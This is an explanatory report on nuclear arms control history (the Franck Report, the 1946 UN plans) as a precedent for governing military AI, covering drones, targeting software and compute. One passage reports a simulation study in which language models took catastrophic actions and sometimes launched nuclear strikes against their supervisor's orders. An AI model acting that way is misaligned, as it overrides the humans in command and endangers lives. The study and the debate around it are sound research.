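# Nuclear arms control as a precedent for governing military AI: the Franck Report, the UN Atomic Energy Commission and the IAEA

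## Why is military AI compared with nuclear weapons?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces develop or use in weapons, intelligence, planning or command. Many people who want limits on it look for guidance to governments' attempts since 1945 to place nuclear weapons under international restraints. The Franck Report, written by scientists in Chicago who had worked on the bomb, called for such restraints in June 1945. The United Nations tried to establish them from 1946 through its Atomic Energy Commission. Since 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had the narrower task of checking that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons.

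In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) found that writers usually compare AI with nuclear weapons because both came from scientific breakthroughs, have strategic value, and are dual-use, with civilian as well as military applications. The argument also often rests on the scale of the possible harm, which is the most disputed point. McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that some experts see little hard evidence that AI threatens human existence. The claim that it does is also more about highly advanced AI in general than about the drones and targeting software that armies use today.

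### Fissile material

A nuclear bomb needs uranium-235, plutonium-239 or one of the few other materials that can sustain its chain reaction, known as fissile materials. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a large enough mass, the reaction multiplies within about a millionth of a second.

Very little of this material occurs naturally. Only about 0.7 per cent of mined uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Each centrifuge separates them only slightly, so a plant links thousands of them. Plutonium is made in reactors, where some of the uranium-238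 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. A separate plant must then dissolve the spent fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, behind heavy shielding because the fuel is intensely radioactive.

Civilian nuclear power uses much of the same equipment as a weapons programme. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce either, and reaching 5 per cent takes well over half the work of reaching 90. A uranium-fuelled power reactor also makes plutonium as it runs. So a state with a large civilian programme already has much of what it would need for a bomb. But these programmes depend on big, expensive plants, which inspectors can check.

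### Three meanings of "the nuclear precedent"

People who invoke the nuclear precedent may have in mind international control, non-proliferation or arms control. These make very different demands on states.

In the 1940s, "international control" meant placing atomic energy under an international body with powers over states, which went further than a promise not to build bombs. As Hatz describes the plans of that time, nations would have surrendered the technology to an organisation that controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would eventually have given up its own bombs, but no such organisation ever came into being.

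Non-proliferation means preventing more states from acquiring a weapon that some already have. Its main instrument is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. As McNamara summarises it, the recognised nuclear powers agreed to disarm eventually, and the other signatories agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. IAEA inspections mostly serve non-proliferation.

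Arms control means agreed limits on the development, number, deployment or use of weapons, usually between rivals who both intend to keep some. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) traces it to the instability the superpowers created by putting more warheads on each missile and building better defences. The resulting agreements included the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. New START, which limited US and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

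The distinction matters because the three approaches have had different results. International control failed, arms control between Washington and Moscow worked for decades but has largely lapsed, and the NPT is still in force. Proposals for AI draw on all three. Among the works in Hatz's review, Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the 1946 idea of international control, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes that a group of cooperating states restrict outsiders' access to essential inputs, and Scharre and Lamberth look for particular military capabilities that rivals might agree to limit. The NPT's record is not evidence that a world authority for AI would work.

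### Kinds of military AI

Nuclear weapons are a single class of device, but military AI covers a range of software and machines, so a rule that suits one use of AI may make no sense for another.

An **autonomous weapon system** is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US military's working definition, in Directive 3000.09, is nearly the same, though a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a revision of the directive. The Norwegian news site Tu.no described a recent case in Ukraine in *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), relaying a New York Times report. A small winged Russian drone apparently tried to reach a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, but it hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this and other drones and believe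 they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found an Nvidia computer module and unencrypted object-recognition code in the wreckage.

The investigators belong to one side in the war, and recognition software can also steer a drone towards a target that a pilot has already picked. The case therefore depends on whether the pilot or the software chose the target, which is hard to determine from wreckage. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) repeats an older and shakier claim about the other side, an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024. Even specialists have trouble saying how autonomous drones have become. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS,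 states in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Part of the difficulty is that "end-to-end" is a stricter standard than the directive's, since it includes planning the route and navigating without GPS.

A **decision-support system** is software that proposes targets, assessments or courses of action to a human commander. The leading American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and other data streams to speed up targeting. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to Pentagon officials. The officials also said that Maven helped the US strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its campaign against Iran,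 or roughly 340 a day. These figures don't show how many of the targets were the right ones. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced harm. Civilian harm rose when the technology was introduced, but the timing alone doesn't show that the software was to blame.

The line between decision support and autonomous weapons is thin. CSIS would redraw it so that any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention counts as an autonomous weapon system, whether it runs in a munition or in the network that directs one.

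**Nuclear command and control** is the people, procedures and systems used to order the release of nuclear weapons or to withhold them. It is the area with the least public evidence of AI use. In 2022 the Pentagon published a strategy for a command network connecting all its forces, with AI helping to organise and analyse incoming information. Fujimoto and Benz report that one of the strategy's five lines of effort was to integrate nuclear command, control and communications into the network. According to CSIS, in March 2026 the deputy defense secretary made Maven, a decision-support system, a permanent programme and in effect the backbone of the network's current version. The Pentagon has therefore planned to connect nuclear command to a network that now has a decision-support system at its centre. Neither the plan nor Maven's new role shows that anyone has let software advise on a launch,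 which would go far beyond connecting the two.

Experiments help explain why the prospect worries people. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, who put 12 language models through simulated crises. Models took catastrophic actions without being told to, and sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Those models are now old, and a simulated crisis is weak evidence of how a tested military system would behave.

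Armed forces get **frontier AI**, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, mainly by buying it. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced agreements on 1 May 2026 to put this technology on its classified networks. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (an older name that the Defense Department now also uses), lists the companies as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It also reports that over 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, in five months.

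The military had been using Anthropic's models. The company wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, a month after another court had struck down a parallel designation under a different law (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). By then Maven users had moved to models from OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had tried to limit military AI through a contract, and the Pentagon bought from other suppliers instead. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called reliance on a single model a mistake (Vincent,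 2026).

### Compute

People who want a physical thing to control in AI, as governments control fissile material, usually choose compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models.

To train a model, computers process enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. A frontier model has many billions of weights or more, and training one can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running a model means applying the finished weights to a new input. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training, though serving millions of users can occupy whole data centres. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without repeating the training.

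Armed forces need compute both to train models and to run them. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official whom Harper quotes, called compute one of the department's biggest challenges, because the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. He wants government-owned centres for that work and containers of computing equipment near the front for running models. The drone in Zaporizhzhia ran its recognition software on a light onboard module. Limits on large data centres might slow the training of frontier models but would barely affect a weapon like that drone.

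Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue for controlling compute because chips, unlike data and algorithms, are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. They also concede that chips give off no detectable radiation, and that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

### What researchers have taken from the comparison

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, wrote the most systematic account of this literature in 2025. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, using terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace" together with "artificial intelligence". From the results and the reference lists of the works she selected, she kept 43 works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain.

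Hatz sorted them by the problem they address. One group covers the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed plans of the 1940s. Another covers international security and strategy, including races and deterrence. A third covers international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is the most popular model and also the most frequent target of criticism. The last covers domestic safety regulation, where the precedent is the rules for nuclear power plants on risk, liability and accident reporting. Hatz finds this group fairly optimistic, but it has the least to do with armed forces.

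Hatz argues that copying an institution is only one use of the nuclear analogy, in reply to critics who often object that AI and nuclear technology are too different for one to guide policy on the other. The analogy also supplies terms and concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals could sabotage it. The analogy offers warnings too, such as Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead. And it widens the range of policies people will consider, because serious officials once proposed giving control of atomic energy to an international body.

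This is a good but incomplete answer to the critics. A warning still depends on likeness, because the failure of the 1946 plans is a lesson for AI only if whatever caused it is present again. Hatz accepts that these uses need "some minimal commonality". Her selection also favours a positive verdict, because she left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no recommendations for AI.

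More important for military AI, Hatz also excluded works that argue for extending existing international agreements or law to particular AI applications, including AI-enabled weapons and military decision support. Much of the practical debate about autonomous weapons consists of such arguments, so her 43 studies show how scholars use nuclear history but are a poor sample of what people propose for weapons.

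### Timeline

- **1945:** Chicago scientists submit the Franck Report in June. The United States tests the first atomic bomb in July and drops two on Japan in August.
- **1946:** The UN General Assembly creates the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January. In June the United States proposes an international Atomic Development Authority.
- **1952:** The General Assembly dissolves the deadlocked commission and gives its work to a new Disarmament Commission. Britain becomes the third country to test a bomb.
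- **1957:** The IAEA begins work.
- **1968:** The NPT opens for signature.
- **1997:** The IAEA's board approves the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it.
- **2023:** The United States issues a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. Three leaders of OpenAI suggest an international body like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence.
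- **2026:** New START expires in February. In May the Pentagon announces its agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks.

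## What did the Franck Report argue, and what came of it?

The Franck Report is a 16-page memorandum that seven scientists on the American bomb project sent to Washington in June 1945, five weeks before the first nuclear test. They asked the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, because a surprise attack could ruin the chance of an agreement to control such weapons. For people who want limits on military AI, the report is a rare example of a weapon's makers proposing controls before anyone had used it.

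### The committee in Chicago

The seven worked at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the wartime Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb. Scientists there had built the first reactor and designed the larger ones that made plutonium. By 1945 they had finished most of this work and had time to think about what would follow.

On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, briefed his staff the next day. According to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, a chapter of the official US history, that briefing prompted the staff to act. James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had emigrated from Germany, formed a committee within days, and it finished its report on 11 June.

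The chemist Eugene Rabinowitch wrote the text. The other members were the physicists Donald Hughes, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and the physician J. J. Nickson. Early drafts dealt almost entirely with controlling atomic energy after the war. Rabinowitch later credited Franck and Szilard with the emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan, which made the report famous. Szilard had helped start the project by drafting the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research.

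Others had already warned privately of an arms race, among them the physicist Niels Bohr and Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research.

### Why the committee wanted an agreement

Science had often provided protection against the weapons it made possible, but Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) could not promise any against nuclear weapons. *The Franck Report* therefore argued that protection would have to come from politics. It then considered three ways the United States might try to stay safe on its own.

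The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep its discoveries secret for long. British scientists knew nearly as much as the Americans, the French would soon catch up, and Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts by 1940. The committee thought Soviet scientists could retrace the American work within a few years, however hard the United States tried to conceal it. Secrecy would also become harder in peacetime, when the project's staff scattered to universities.

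The United States could try to corner the uranium. Friendly powers controlled the largest known deposits, but Czechoslovakia had old mines, and the Soviet Union covered about a fifth of the world's land. The committee thought the chance that so large a country had no big reserves was too small to rely on. The project's military head, General Leslie Groves, disagreed. The historian Wellerstein (2012) explains in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that Groves was secretly buying up ores and considered them even more important than secrecy to an American monopoly.

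The United States could instead rely on its industry to outbuild everyone else, but the committee argued that this would only give the country more and better bombs. A rival who feared falling behind might be tempted to strike first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities in advance. The committee estimated that an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy 500 square miles or more, and American industry and population were concentrated in a few large cities. Without an agreement, the committee saw no protection except dispersing those cities and their industries. It admitted that this would be staggeringly difficult, and included the idea to show what the lack of an agreement would mean.

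The argument about industrial strength has held up less well than the other two. The Franck Report gave little weight to retaliation, which then depended on aircraft. The superpowers later put missiles in hardened silos and submarines, so that neither could expect to escape a counterstrike, and neither has attacked the other with nuclear weapons. People still dispute how much of that was due to deterrence and how much to luck.

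The committee concluded that only an international agreement could give lasting safety. It thought every major power had reason to want one, including the Soviet Union, whose leaders would dread losing Moscow and Leningrad. It believed the obstacle was "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement". The committee inferred this from what the Soviet government stood to lose, and offered no evidence of what Stalin wanted.

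### Two arguments against a surprise attack

The Franck Report warned that an unannounced attack on Japan would damage the trust needed for international control of the bomb. The attack would shock the Soviet Union, neutral countries and even allies, and they would then find it hard to trust an American proposal to abolish a weapon that the United States had built in secret and used without warning. The committee also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight, since ordinary bombing had already burned much of the country's largest cities.

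The Franck Report proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, which in 1945 still largely meant the wartime alliance, in the desert or on a barren island. The United States could then say that it had such a weapon, had not used it, and was ready to give up its use and work with other nations on supervision.

The committee's second argument gets much less attention. If the chances of effective control were poor, it argued, any display of the bomb would start an arms race, and the United States would do better to delay the start and extend its lead. The project had taken about three years to reach its first stage, making fissile material in huge and expensive plants. The committee expected a second stage to turn common uranium and thorium into bomb material far more easily, giving the United States a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then,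 it was better to let other countries enter the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork", so even a demonstration might be a mistake.

This argument holds "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations", in the committee's words, so someone who cared only about American power could accept it. Describing the report as a moral protest, as is common, therefore leaves out half of its case. Both arguments count against a surprise attack, but they lead to different conclusions about a demonstration. The choice between them depends on how likely an agreement was, which the committee left to the government to judge. The committee also conceded that Congress might not fund further work on a weapon it had never seen, and that long secrecy could itself cause distrust.

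The case for delay was weaker than the committee could have known, because the Soviet government was learning about the project from informants inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

The Franck Report left open the possibility of using the bomb against Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and American public opinion approved. Other countries would then share responsibility for the decision. The United States might first issue an ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate a particular region. The report compared the bomb with poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled but not used. The public opposed using gas even to shorten the war.

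### Rationing, bookkeeping and denaturing

The committee offered its ideas on control as preliminary suggestions for statesmen and lawyers to study. The simplest was to ration uranium ore. Agents of an international control board would live at the mines and record their output. Each country would receive too little ore to separate uranium-235 on a large scale. This limit would also rule out nuclear power, though countries could still make radioactive materials for science, industry and medicine.

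A more ambitious agreement, which needed more trust, would not limit production, but the board would track every pound of uranium after it left the mines. The IAEA's inspectors later built their work on similar accounting. The committee warned that a country with some pure fissile material could use it repeatedly to make more from thorium, so the board would have to track thorium as well.

Bookkeeping would not stop a country from openly building up a large stock of fissile material, leaving the agreement and turning the stock into bombs. To slow such a country down, the committee passed on a suggestion to "denature" the material by mixing it with other isotopes that would make it useless for weapons but still fit for power. The country would then have to develop a way to purify the mixture before it could make bombs, which the committee expected to take two or three years. Denaturing later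 proved much less effective than its supporters had hoped.

The Franck Report insisted on real inspection, whatever the method of control, because no country could stake its existence on other countries' signatures. It treated any attempt to obstruct the inspectors as abandoning the agreement, but did not discuss what the other countries should do then.

### Reception in Washington

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), one of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that the secretary was out of town, and Franck left the report with an assistant. Compton added a covering note that urged Stimson to study the report but criticised the committee for not considering how many lives the bomb might save. He also objected that unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have "no adequate warning"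 of what another war would bring.

The question then went to the Interim Committee's scientific panel of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. On 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They advised telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before it was used. They also said they had no special competence in the political and military problems it raised.

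*Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (von Hippel and Yoshida, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2016) points out that the panel answered a different question from the one Franck's committee had raised. The committee wanted to show the bomb to the allies to prepare for postwar control, while the panel asked whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. The criticism is fair, but the panel did consider the postwar world. Its members sided with colleagues who believed that military use would improve international prospects because those colleagues cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon.

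On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed that the United States should use the bomb at the first opportunity, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings. It also recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the project at the coming Allied conference, as many of the scientists also wanted. At Potsdam in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

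Stimson may never have seen the full report. The best evidence that he knew its contents is a memorandum of 26 June from his assistant George Harrison. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents, notes that Harrison's memorandum summarised the report's basic arguments for Stimson. By then the Interim Committee had made its recommendation twice. No record shows that Truman received the report. His adviser Clark Clifford wrote in 1991 that Truman had told him he considered a demonstration and decided it wouldn't be enough, but Clifford published this more than four decades after the event.

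The report also faced a long-standing assumption that the United States would use the bomb in the war. The U.S. Army's official history quotes Stimson as saying that, between 1941 and 1945, he never heard the president or any other responsible official suggest otherwise. In a television interview, Groves (1963) dismissed the Chicago group's debates as "academic discussions" by people less busy than the rest of the project.

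### Would a demonstration have worked?

At lunch on 31 May, before Franck's committee existed, Lawrence had raised the idea of demonstrating the bomb. Most of the people there rejected it, according to another part of the official history, *The Manhattan Project*. They objected that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners to the site, and that a failed warning would reduce the shock of the real attack.

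A demonstration also posed physical problems. Von Hippel and Yoshida considered a night explosion over Tokyo Bay. The fireball would have been brightest after about 1.5 seconds and faded to a tenth of that brightness by eight seconds. Few officials would have seen it, it might have blinded some of those who did, and it would have left no lasting evidence. An explosion over forested mountains within 50 kilometres of Tokyo looks more promising. People in the capital could have seen the flash, and officials could have inspected an area of flattened and burned trees three kilometres across. Von Hippel and Yoshida think this might have affected Japan's leaders as much as the destruction of Hiroshima, 700 kilometres away.

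Historians still disagree about how much the bombings contributed to Japan's surrender, and some give more weight to the Soviet attack on Japanese-held Manchuria on 8 August. If they are right, a harmless explosion would probably not have ended the war, since even destroying a city was not enough. However, the emperor cited the new bomb in his surrender broadcast. A third bomb would have been ready by about 18 August and the invasion was not due until November, which weakens the objection that there were too few bombs to spare one for a demonstration.

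It is unclear whether a demonstration would have won Soviet trust, as the committee intended. Von Hippel and Yoshida doubt that even a demonstration and an offer of international control would have prevented the arms race, given Stalin's paranoia. They also doubt that the world would have formed as strong a taboo against nuclear weapons without the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Compton had similarly told Stimson in June 1945 that perhaps only military use would persuade countries to make the sacrifices that lasting security required.

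### Szilard's petition

Szilard was dissatisfied with the report and wanted scientists to state the moral case directly to the president. In a cover letter to colleagues with an early draft of his petition, Szilard (1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*) recalled that many people condemned Germans for their silence about Nazi crimes. He wrote that scientists on the project would have less excuse for staying silent.

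The final version of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) is dated 17 July. Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities. They accepted that atomic attacks might be an effective way to fight. Besides Szilard, Nickson was the only member of Franck's committee to sign. Franck and Rabinowitch did not sign because they thought the petition would weaken the report.

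Gest, a chemist who signed a related petition at the project's Tennessee site, later traced the documents in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* and counted about 150 signatures across the various versions. Szilard gave the Chicago petition to Compton on 19 July, and Groves had it sent by a roundabout route. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before Hiroshima, and Harrison put it in a secret file. In a May 1946 memorandum, an official explained that there was no point in sending the petition to the White House because the proper authorities had already settled the question. The army kept the petition classified until 1958.

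Colonel Kenneth Nichols forwarded the petition to Groves with the results of a poll. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports that 23 of about 150 scientists, or 15 per cent, favoured using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. Another 46 per cent chose a "military demonstration in Japan", followed by a new chance to surrender before full use. The phrase could mean an attack on a military target or a display nearby. Nichols added the two groups and concluded that most of the scientists supported the existing plans. In 1960 *U.S. News & World Report* instead combined the 46 per cent with those who wanted a demonstration in the United States, and found that 72 per cent wanted some demonstration before full use. The poll shows that most of the scientists wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender, but it can't show how many would have approved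 of the bombing of Hiroshima.

### The edited text of 1946

In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the army to declassify the report. The army agreed, but in February it told him to make eight changes. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which he had co-founded, printed the edited text on 1 May.

Some of the changes concerned technical secrets. The army removed references to thorium, whose importance to the United States was probably still secret. The committee had called the bomb "a million" times more destructive than the German rocket bomb, and the censor changed this to "thousand". Wellerstein suspects that the original figure hinted too strongly at the hydrogen bomb. The rocket carried about a ton of explosive, and no ordinary fission bomb of the time could approach a million tons.

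Other changes were political. The censor cut the statement that the way the bomb first appeared would be of great, perhaps "fateful", importance. He also cut a warning that surprise use could destroy all chance of an agreement, and the closing appeal to put long-term policy above military expediency. The committee had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", which the censor changed to "considerations, merely, of military tactics". In 2014 Wellerstein deciphered a sentence that someone had obliterated in the original typescript. In it, the committee worried that unannounced use might lead other countries to see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not completely sure of the word "nascent".

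The edited version still circulates widely, for instance as *The "Franck Report"*, and it differs from the original in ways that the army's list doesn't explain. It leaves out the doubt that the first bombs would make Japan surrender. In the original, the United States would follow a demonstration by declaring itself ready to give up the bomb's use and join others in working out supervision. The edited text makes this offer conditional on other nations also renouncing the bomb and agreeing to effective control. Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, quotes the conditional offer as the committee's advice to Truman. Nobody has established who rewrote these passages.

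### What the committee predicted and what it changed

Franck's committee predicted that without an agreement the arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. In November 1955, about ten years after Hiroshima, it tested a hydrogen bomb comparable to the American design, although its stockpile did not overtake the American one until the late 1970s.

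The committee's forecast for the first Soviet test was very good, but its reasoning was only partly right. It expected Soviet scientists to work out the bomb from what they already knew. They were able to do so, but for their first test they copied the American plutonium design, which spies had given them. Espionage probably saved them time, and it strengthens the committee's case against relying on secrecy.

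The committee underestimated how soon a powerful bomb could be built. It thought a weapon equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be possible "ten years hence", but the United States tested one of about that size five weeks later. The edited text replaces "ten years hence" with "at present", which makes the committee look better informed than it was.

The Franck committee expected an arms race after any display of the bomb unless an agreement followed. The race that occurred fits that forecast, but it can't test the committee's claim about trust or prove that a demonstration would have been better than bombing Hiroshima. Kutchesfahani writes that the bombings "might have been prevented" if the Truman administration had listened. The government could have chosen differently, but the Interim Committee had made its recommendation ten days before the report was finished, and there is no sign that the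 report changed anyone's mind.

Kutchesfahani calls the Franck Report the seminal document on nuclear arms control, as do von Hippel and Yoshida. But the public could not read it until May 1946, after American officials had published the study on which they would base their proposal to the United Nations.

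## What did the United Nations plan for atomic energy in 1946?

The United Nations set up its Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to propose ways of using atomic energy without building atomic weapons. In June the commission received two rival plans. The United States wanted an international authority to take over the dangerous parts of every country's nuclear industry, after which the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which officials and consultants wrote that spring, contains most of the thinking behind the American plan and is the fullest account of what "international control" meant.

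### How the idea reached governments

About a year before Franck's committee met, Niels Bohr took his fears of a postwar arms race to Churchill, in May 1944, and to Roosevelt, in August. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the period for lessons about AI, recounts these appeals. Bohr wanted the two leaders to tell the Soviet government about the bomb before it was ready, so that talks on control could begin while the three countries were still allies. Churchill and Roosevelt refused in September and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing.

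On 30 September 1944 Vannevar Bush and his colleague in war research, Harvard president James Conant, sent Stimson a memorandum on the same problem. They expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years. According to *The Manhattan Project*, they believed that only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could protect the United States from the bigger bombs that would follow. Wu's study for Congress, *The Baruch Plan* (1972), names them as the main advocates of the committee that became Stimson's Interim Committee.

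Public diplomacy began after Hiroshima. On 15 November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, issued a joint declaration in Washington. They called for international control because the bomb was so destructive, there was no adequate defence against it, and no nation could keep a monopoly on it. They offered to share basic science with all nations but withheld industrial know-how until safeguards existed, because much of it was as useful for making bombs as for generating power. They asked the United Nations to set up a commission, and admitted that safeguards alone could not stop a nation bent on aggression from making bombs.

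The Soviet Union joined the proposal at a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow that December. Wu reports that the Soviet side secured an important provision making the commission answer to the Security Council on matters of security. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, so neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have to accept a plan it disliked.

The Franck Report probably contributed little to any of this. Bohr, Bush and Conant had argued for international control before the report was written, and Bush and Conant then sat on both the Interim Committee and the committee that oversaw the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The two reports share some ideas, such as controlling uranium at the mine and denaturing it, but Franck's committee had only passed on the suggestion of denaturing, and scientists across the project knew the same physics. Scientists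 played a more visible part after the bomb became public. By the end of 1945, Zaidi and Dafoe write, they had organised several groups to campaign for international control.

### Resolution 1(I)

The UN General Assembly created the Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946 in its first numbered resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*. The resolution passed by 47 votes to none, with four of the 51 members not voting. The commission's twelve members were the eleven states then on the Security Council and Canada, which had taken part in the wartime project and kept its seat even when it was not on the Council.

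The UN General Assembly asked the commission for specific proposals on four tasks:

- exchanging basic scientific information among all nations for peaceful ends;
- controlling atomic energy as far as necessary to ensure that states used it only for peaceful purposes;
- eliminating atomic weapons, and all other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction", from national armaments;
- protecting states that kept the agreement against those that broke it, through inspection and other safeguards.

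The commission could only make recommendations. It reported to the Security Council, which could direct its work on security and withhold its reports from publication. The work was to proceed in stages, each building enough confidence for the next.

The resolution did not say what the stages were. It listed the elimination of weapons after control but did not require that order. Governments could cite the stages to argue for control first, or the third task to argue for disarmament first. The vote therefore showed wide agreement on the aims but very little about how to reach them.

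### Why inspection was not enough

The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, had already appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for the talks. Its other members were Bush, Conant, General Groves and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. They recruited five consultants to work on the problem full time. David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company, led the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer was its only physicist, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After just over seven weeks, they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which offered its proposals as "a place to begin", not a finished plan. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) identifies Oppenheimer as the report's primary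 author.

The consultants, like most people, started with the idea of inspection. States would run their own nuclear industries, promise not to build bombs, and admit international inspectors to check. After studying what this would involve, the consultants agreed unanimously that inspection could not be the main safeguard.

Because power and weapons programmes share so much equipment, an inspector at a legal plant would have to find out what its owners meant to do with the product. Inspectors would have to do this at every stage from the mine to the weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. Inspectors would also have to check people as well as meters and accounts, and track where scientists worked. The consultants thought Americans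 would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. Inspectors would face the same problem of judging intent under an agreement that let states train AI models for civilian purposes but not for military ones.

Inspectors would also fall behind the technology. They could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and good scientists would not want to spend their careers policing other people's plants. The consultants compared the likely recruits with the men who had joined Prohibition squads.

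The Acheson-Lilienthal Report gave the most weight to rivalry between states. If every country could legally mine uranium and run reactors, it argued, each would suspect the others of preparing to break their promise, and that suspicion would be a reason to start a secret programme. More or better inspectors would not remove that motive. The argument counted against the bookkeeping proposed in the Franck Report, which left the plants in national hands, and against the kind of inspection the IAEA later adopted.

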